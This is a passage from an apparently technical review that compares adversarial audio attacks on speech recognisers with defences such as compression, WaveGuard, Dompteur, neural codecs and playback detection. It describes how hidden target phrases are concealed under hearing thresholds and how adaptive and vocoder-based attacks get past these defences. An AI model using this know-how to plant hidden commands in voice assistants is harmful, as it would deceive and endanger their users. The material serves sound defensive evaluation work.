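| | Two-step (Qin and colleagues) | Integrated (Ettenhofer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden examples that listeners found noisy or not clean | 23% | 64% |
| Original recordings that they found noisy or not clean | 19% | 18% |
| Hidden examples judged identical to the original | 76% | 44% |
| Robust, hidden examples found noisy or not clean | 83% | 94% |
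| Word error rate of robust, hidden examples in simulated rooms | 23.0% | 26.4% |

The two-step examples seem better hidden, and the gap between 23% and 64% is large, though the studies used different recognisers, target phrases and listeners. Ettenhofer and colleagues also asked about "unusual noise, artifacts, manipulations", which may have made their listeners more suspicious. The word error rates depend on how the researchers counted failures. Qin and colleagues' figure probably leaves out the fifth of their examples that did not stay robust after hiding. If the integrated attack's failures were left out too, its rate would be about 4%, and it would look much more robust than the two-step attack.

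A fair test would run both methods with the same recogniser, recordings, target phrases, simulated rooms, masking model and total number of iterations, and include every failure in the results. It would also include a third version that keeps the same loss but holds α at zero for a fixed period, to show whether any difference comes from the delay or from the other changes between stages.

Work from 2025 and 2026 does not directly compare staged and joint optimisation. *CloneShield* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) protects voice recordings from cloning in two stages. The first finds a single perturbation for a group of recordings, and the second adjusts it for each recording to make it less audible. The paper compares this method with other protection methods, but not with a version that optimises for protection and low audibility together. *DUAP*, by Sun and colleagues, tests a joint loss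 with and without masking, but does not test a staged version.

Schwarzer and colleagues come closest to testing this, in their attacks on networks that remove noise from speech. In the attacks that did not involve a room, they enforced the masking threshold from the first step. They also tried a method related to Qin and colleagues', which adjusts the weight on a masking penalty during optimisation. They report that it performed worse, but give no figures. This favours a strict limit over an adjustable penalty, but the task was easier than producing a chosen phrase, because the attack only had to make the output unintelligible.

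When Schwarzer and colleagues added a simulated room, they started with masking thresholds that were far too high and lowered them gradually. They no longer applied the full limit from the start because the harder problem needed more freedom early in the search.

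## What happens when a defender processes the audio first?

A defender can change the audio before transcribing it. Hidden perturbations are vulnerable to this because the masking loss puts them where people hear little, which is also where lossy compression discards detail. In the earlier example, a 70 dB component at 1,000 Hz hides anything below 42.7 dB at 1,200 Hz, so an attacker could put a 40 dB perturbation there. But an MP3 encoder that uses the same hearing model can add up to 42.7 dB of rounding error at 1,200 Hz. At that level, the error would be stronger than the perturbation, and a listener would notice neither.

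For this reason, several studies listed in *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) have proposed MP3 compression as a defence. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reviews other defences, which round the samples, smooth them, add noise, filter out some frequencies or rebuild the speech with a generative model. These methods work partly because of masking, but also because most adversarial recordings lie just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can undo them. MP3 compression defeated all 500 of Das and colleagues' examples, although the attack that produced them used no masking.

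### Comparing two transcripts

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation. It flags the recording as adversarial if the two transcripts differ by more than a set share of their letters. This method relies on mild processing changing the transcript of ordinary speech less than it changes an attacker's target phrase, and it doesn't have to recover the original words.

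They tried five transformations:

- rounding every sample to one of 64 levels;
- reducing the sampling rate to 6,000 Hz and restoring it, which removes everything above 3,000 Hz;
- turning down very low and very high frequencies;
- reducing the sound to the energy in 80 frequency bands and rebuilding a waveform from those energies (mel inversion);
- describing each 25-millisecond window by the resonances of a simplified vocal tract, and rebuilding the speech by passing noise through them (linear predictive coding).

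The test used 100 Common Voice recordings and included both of Qin and colleagues' attacks on Lingvo. Without the defence, the hidden attack succeeded every time and the robust one succeeded 47% of the time, close to the rate Qin and colleagues reported for examples that were both robust and hidden. Four of the transformations separated adversarial from ordinary recordings with 100% accuracy for both attacks. Rounding was 99% accurate for the hidden attack and 95% accurate for the robust one.

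The transcripts show a clearer difference between the attacks. In one hidden example, Lingvo output "hey google" for a recording of "this is no place for you". Four of the five transformations restored the original sentence exactly, and filtering got one word wrong. In a robust example with the target "hey google cancel my medical appointment", rounding changed the output only to "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". Three of the others produced mostly nonsense that still ended in "appointment", and lowering the sampling rate recovered little of the original beyond the words "and not far". Hussain and colleagues also found that, on average, the hidden perturbation was easy to remove while the robust one partly survived. Training on simulated rooms therefore gave some protection against other kinds of processing, but the output still changed enough for a detector to catch the attack.

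### Removing what people cannot hear

Some of the Bochum researchers who had attacked Kaldi with hidden perturbations later built a defence from the same hearing thresholds. *Dompteur* describes a filter that sets a component of the sound at time n and frequency k to zero if

S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ,

where S is the component's level, H is the hearing threshold and Φ is a safety margin in decibels. With Φ = 0, the filter removes only what the model treats as inaudible. A larger Φ also removes some quiet but audible sound. A second filter keeps only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz.

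The researchers then retrained Kaldi on filtered speech, because an ordinary recogniser relies partly on sound that people can't hear. Filtering the input of an unmodified Kaldi raised its word error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%. The retrained version scored 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech, so it no longer relied much on the inaudible part. Limiting the frequencies without removing masked sound improved Kaldi slightly, to 5.55%. The loss of accuracy for ordinary users comes mainly from the safety margin, Φ. With Φ at 14 dB, the error rate was 7.83%, about a third higher than for unmodified Kaldi.

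The original hidden attack, run unchanged against this defence, produced no working examples. This was an easy test for the defence, because the attack puts its perturbation exactly where the filter removes sound.

### Does a defence make the attacker louder?

In a fairer test, the attacker knows the defence and includes it in the optimisation. Hussain and colleagues ran such an attack on DeepSpeech, requiring it to transcribe the audio as the target phrase both before and after the transformation. They raised the limit on the perturbation's size until the detector did no better than guessing. The table gives the perturbation's peak level relative to the recording's, using Carlini and Wagner's measure.

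| Transformation | Peak level when the detector failed | Increase over no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | −45.3 dB | – |
| Turning down low and high frequencies | −44.1 dB | 1.2 dB |
| Rounding | −36.7 dB | 8.6 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | −32.7 dB | 12.6 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | −16.7 dB | 28.6 dB |
| Mel inversion | −15.1 dB | 30.2 dB |

The simple transformations made little difference to an informed attacker, although they had looked almost perfect in the earlier test. The two that rebuild the speech from a compact description raised the perturbation's amplitude roughly thirtyfold. With the perturbation at −29.4 dB, a defender using mel inversion still classified 95.5% of recordings correctly. These two transformations keep mostly the parts of the audio that carry the spoken sounds, so the attacker has to change something closer to the speech itself. For comparison, Carlini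 and Wagner had to make their perturbation about 15 dB louder for it to survive MP3 compression.

A perturbation at −15 dB is probably easy to hear, but Hussain and colleagues did not run a listening test. Their attack limited only the perturbation's peak level. An attack with a masking loss might have needed just as much power but hidden the perturbation better.

*Dompteur* gives more direct evidence. The researchers attacked 50 five-second recordings with the target "send secret financial report". For each recording, they tried four step sizes and kept the successful attack with the least noise. The table shows how the result depends on the safety margin.

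| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, no hiding | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Unmodified Kaldi, hidden perturbation | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Defended, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Defended, Φ = 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Defended, Φ = 9 dB | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Defended, Φ = 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Defended, Φ = 14 dB | 0 | – |

The paper's main result is that the defence forces attackers to add 24.33 dB of noise. This figure is the difference between the hidden attack on unmodified Kaldi and the attack at Φ = 12 dB. Only two examples worked at that setting, so the average means little. The 9 dB result is more reliable. About half the attacks still worked at that setting, and they were about 16 dB noisier than the hidden ones.

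Removing only inaudible sound (Φ = 0) had much less effect. Every attack succeeded, at a ratio only 2.4 dB worse than that of the unhidden attack on unmodified Kaldi. For music, the attack on the defended recogniser was 3 dB cleaner than the unhidden one. Narrowing the range of frequencies didn't make the attacks noisier, because the attacker moved the perturbation into the frequencies that remained. So most of the measured increase in noise comes from discarding sound that people can hear, which also makes the recogniser less accurate for ordinary users. The researchers recommend a margin of at least 12 dB, which raises the word error rate on ordinary speech by at least 1.82 percentage points.

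The ratio doesn't account for masking, so it can't show how much more noticeable the noise became at Φ = 0. To test this, the researchers recruited 355 people to rate the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong. They favoured the attacker by using the least noisy successful attacks at the 12 dB margin, but listeners still clearly distinguished the attacks on the defended system from clean audio and from the hidden attacks on unmodified Kaldi.

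### Neural codecs and weak attacks

Neural audio codecs use trained networks to compress speech far more than MP3 does. One network converts each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. The codec replaces this list with the closest entry in a learned codebook, then approximates the remaining error with an entry from a second codebook, and so on. Another network rebuilds the sound from the chosen entries. This process removes fine detail that does not resemble anything in the codebooks, which may include the perturbation.

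Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three neural codecs against attacks that only try to spoil the transcript. The codecs worked well as a defense when the attacker ignored them. A faint perturbation raised the word error rate of Whisper's base model from 5% to 38%. The conventional codecs MP3 and Opus each reduced it to about 19%, and the neural codecs reduced it to between 9% and 11%. The attack harmed wav2vec 2.0 less, leaving it with an error rate of 10%. MP3 and Opus raised that rate to about 17%, doing more damage than the perturbation had, while the neural codecs lowered it to about 5 or 6%. A medium number of codebooks usually worked best, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation.

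The researchers then tried an attack that included the codec but, like Carlini and Wagner with MP3, ignored it when computing gradients. Whisper's error rate was even lower, at only about 7%, although the perturbations could be up to five times as large as before. This reflects a poor attack rather than a strong defence, because a larger limit also allows every smaller perturbation, so a competent attacker should do at least as well as before.

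A third attack, which represented the codec's choices more accurately, caused far more errors at small and medium numbers of codebooks and largely removed the advantage of a medium number. Prescott and colleagues conclude that a codec's apparent protection depends on the attack used to test it. They did not test attacks that aim to produce a target phrase, which might be harder to get through a codec.

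This makes other good results for codecs hard to interpret. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), the neural codec EnCodec stopped almost all attacks on a language model that takes audio input. But the attacks did not account for the codec, and the researchers expected that an attacker who knew about it could adapt. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which covers a denial-of-service attack on speech language models, gives the same caution about compression and adds that such processing takes time and may degrade the speech.

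### Losing the phrase but keeping the damage

Processing the audio affects an attacker's ability to produce a chosen phrase much more than the ability to cause errors in general. *IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial audio to protect privacy. It replaces sensitive words in a recording with misleading ones, and an authorised user can later restore the original. The change is loud because it is also meant to stop people from hearing the words. It had about half the power of the recording on LibriSpeech and 17 times the recording's power on TIMIT, another collection of read speech.

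Processing the audio usually stopped even this loud perturbation from producing the chosen replacement words. The table gives the share of recordings in which a version of DeepSpeech still output them.

| Processing | Common Voice | TIMIT | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Averaging neighbouring samples | 8.0% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Median of neighbouring samples | 13.5% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
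| Opus | 19.5% | 9.0% | 30.0% |
| MP3 | 25.0% | 19.5% | 32.0% |
| Low-pass filter | 26.0% | 38.0% | 50.5% |
| Added noise | 45.0% | 32.0% | 57.5% |
| Rounding | 59.0% | 34.5% | 68.5% |

In every one of these tests, however, DeepSpeech failed to output the original words at least 98.5% of the time. This is partly because any wrong output counts as disruption, which makes disruption easier to achieve than the one target output. Zhu and colleagues credit their strong perturbation, but their method also lowers the volume of the sensitive words before adding it, and compression can't restore a word that is barely audible. They did not test recordings with the words turned down and no perturbation, so it is unclear how much the perturbation contributes.

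Attacks that only disrupt the transcript are also harder to detect than attacks with a target phrase. Hussain and colleagues tested an attack that uses one perturbation to spoil many transcripts. Their detector classified 83% to 92% of recordings correctly, compared with at least 95% for attacks with a target phrase. A spoiled transcript still shares words with the original, so the transcripts before and after processing differ less.

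### Detecting attacks after playback

Playing a recording aloud is also a form of processing, and a detector has to tolerate the traces it leaves. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to study this for speaker verification, where a system checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. The dataset has about 630,000 samples, totalling nearly 800 hours. They played adversarial speech through three loudspeakers and recorded it on three phones, 30 centimetres away in a soundproof studio.

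The effect of playback depended heavily on the system under attack. Playback cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 33.5% against a network that learns its features from the raw waveform. Including a learned simulation of playback in the attack raised the rate to 66.9%. Against a network that uses hand-designed spectral features, the rate stayed at 100% even without the simulation.

An established detector compares the speaker score before and after a network rebuilds the voice, much as WaveGuard compares transcripts. It missed 30% of the attacks. Wang and colleagues instead trained a detector only on genuine speech, so that it would flag anything unusual, including unfamiliar attacks. Its equal error rate, the error rate when it misses attacks as often as it flags genuine speech, was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for the established method.

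That false alarm rate is still too high for everyday use. If one recording in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise more than 100 false alarms for each attack. It flagged 2.6% of genuine audiobook recordings but 19.9% of genuine YouTube clips, which have more background noise and more varied recording conditions. Such a detector may therefore flag some audio simply because it was recorded poorly.

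### Sounding natural instead of identical

A defender who listens to a suspicious recording rarely has the original for comparison. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) therefore argue that an attack only has to be plausible, meaning that a listener trained for the application should believe the recording could have come from an ordinary source, such as a noisy phone line. They consider inaudibility unnecessary and impossible to prove, since it depends on the volume, the equipment and the listener. For some attacks, plausibility can be the harder test. A song with a hidden command may sound pleasant, but it would be odd in a call to a bank. Listeners with minimal training called such clips abnormal 93.7% of the time.

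The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) takes this idea further. It slightly changes learned features of the speech, then uses a vocoder, a network that generates speech from such features, to produce a new waveform. Because the vocoder was trained on real speech, its output tends to sound like speech as long as the changes to the features stay within limits. The attack adds no separate sound for a filter to remove or a masking threshold to hide.

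The researchers computed the attack on Whisper's small model without any defence, then tested the same audio on defended versions. The table compares this attack with two others that add sound to the waveform. All figures are word error rates on LibriSpeech, and a higher rate means a more successful attack.

| | No defence | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
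| Ordinary speech | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 5.7–5.9% |
| Short sound that silences Whisper | 99.5% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 5.9–6.1% |
| Strongest other waveform attack | 78.8% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 30–39% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 67–71% |

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) explains that AudioPure uses a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, to restore the input. Adversarial training trains the recogniser on adversarial examples. Both defences considerably weakened the waveform attacks but had little effect on the feature-vocoder attack. Against the researchers' version of WaveGuard, the feature-vocoder attack did only slightly better than the strongest waveform attack. That test measured transcription errors, so it doesn't show how many clips WaveGuard would catch in its original role of flagging suspicious audio.

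Rebuilding the speech doesn't cause the errors by itself, since the word error rate was only 6.6% without the loss that attacks Whisper. The adversarial audio also produced error rates of 53% on Whisper's large model and about 40% on two recognisers of a different design. When it was played aloud to smartphones, the error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for ordinary speech played the same way, though this test covered only three speakers in one indoor setting.

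Ten volunteers heard no difference between the original and altered clips in 86% of pairs, and no significant distortion in 92% of single clips. When they transcribed the altered clips, they got about 5% of the words wrong. The test had no control pairs of identical clips, so it is hard to know how attentive the volunteers were. Even so, these results are strong evidence that an attack can get past current defences without sounding noisy.

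The feature-vocoder attack also leaves little for a refinement stage to do, because the vocoder makes the result sound natural from the first iteration. Fifty steps take about ten seconds, whereas Qin and colleagues needed 5,000 iterations to hide a perturbation. But the two attacks aren't directly comparable, because the feature-vocoder attack only causes errors. It doesn't have to make Whisper produce a chosen output, which is the requirement that made the first stage of the two-step method so long.

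The evidence that defences make attacks more audible is stronger for attacks that aim for a chosen phrase, although it comes from 2021 and from older recognisers. The long-term aim in *Dompteur* is a recogniser so close to human hearing that any change strong enough to produce the phrase would make people hear it too. A vocoder could run into the same limit, because the most natural speech that a recogniser transcribes as "open the door" may be a voice saying "open the door".
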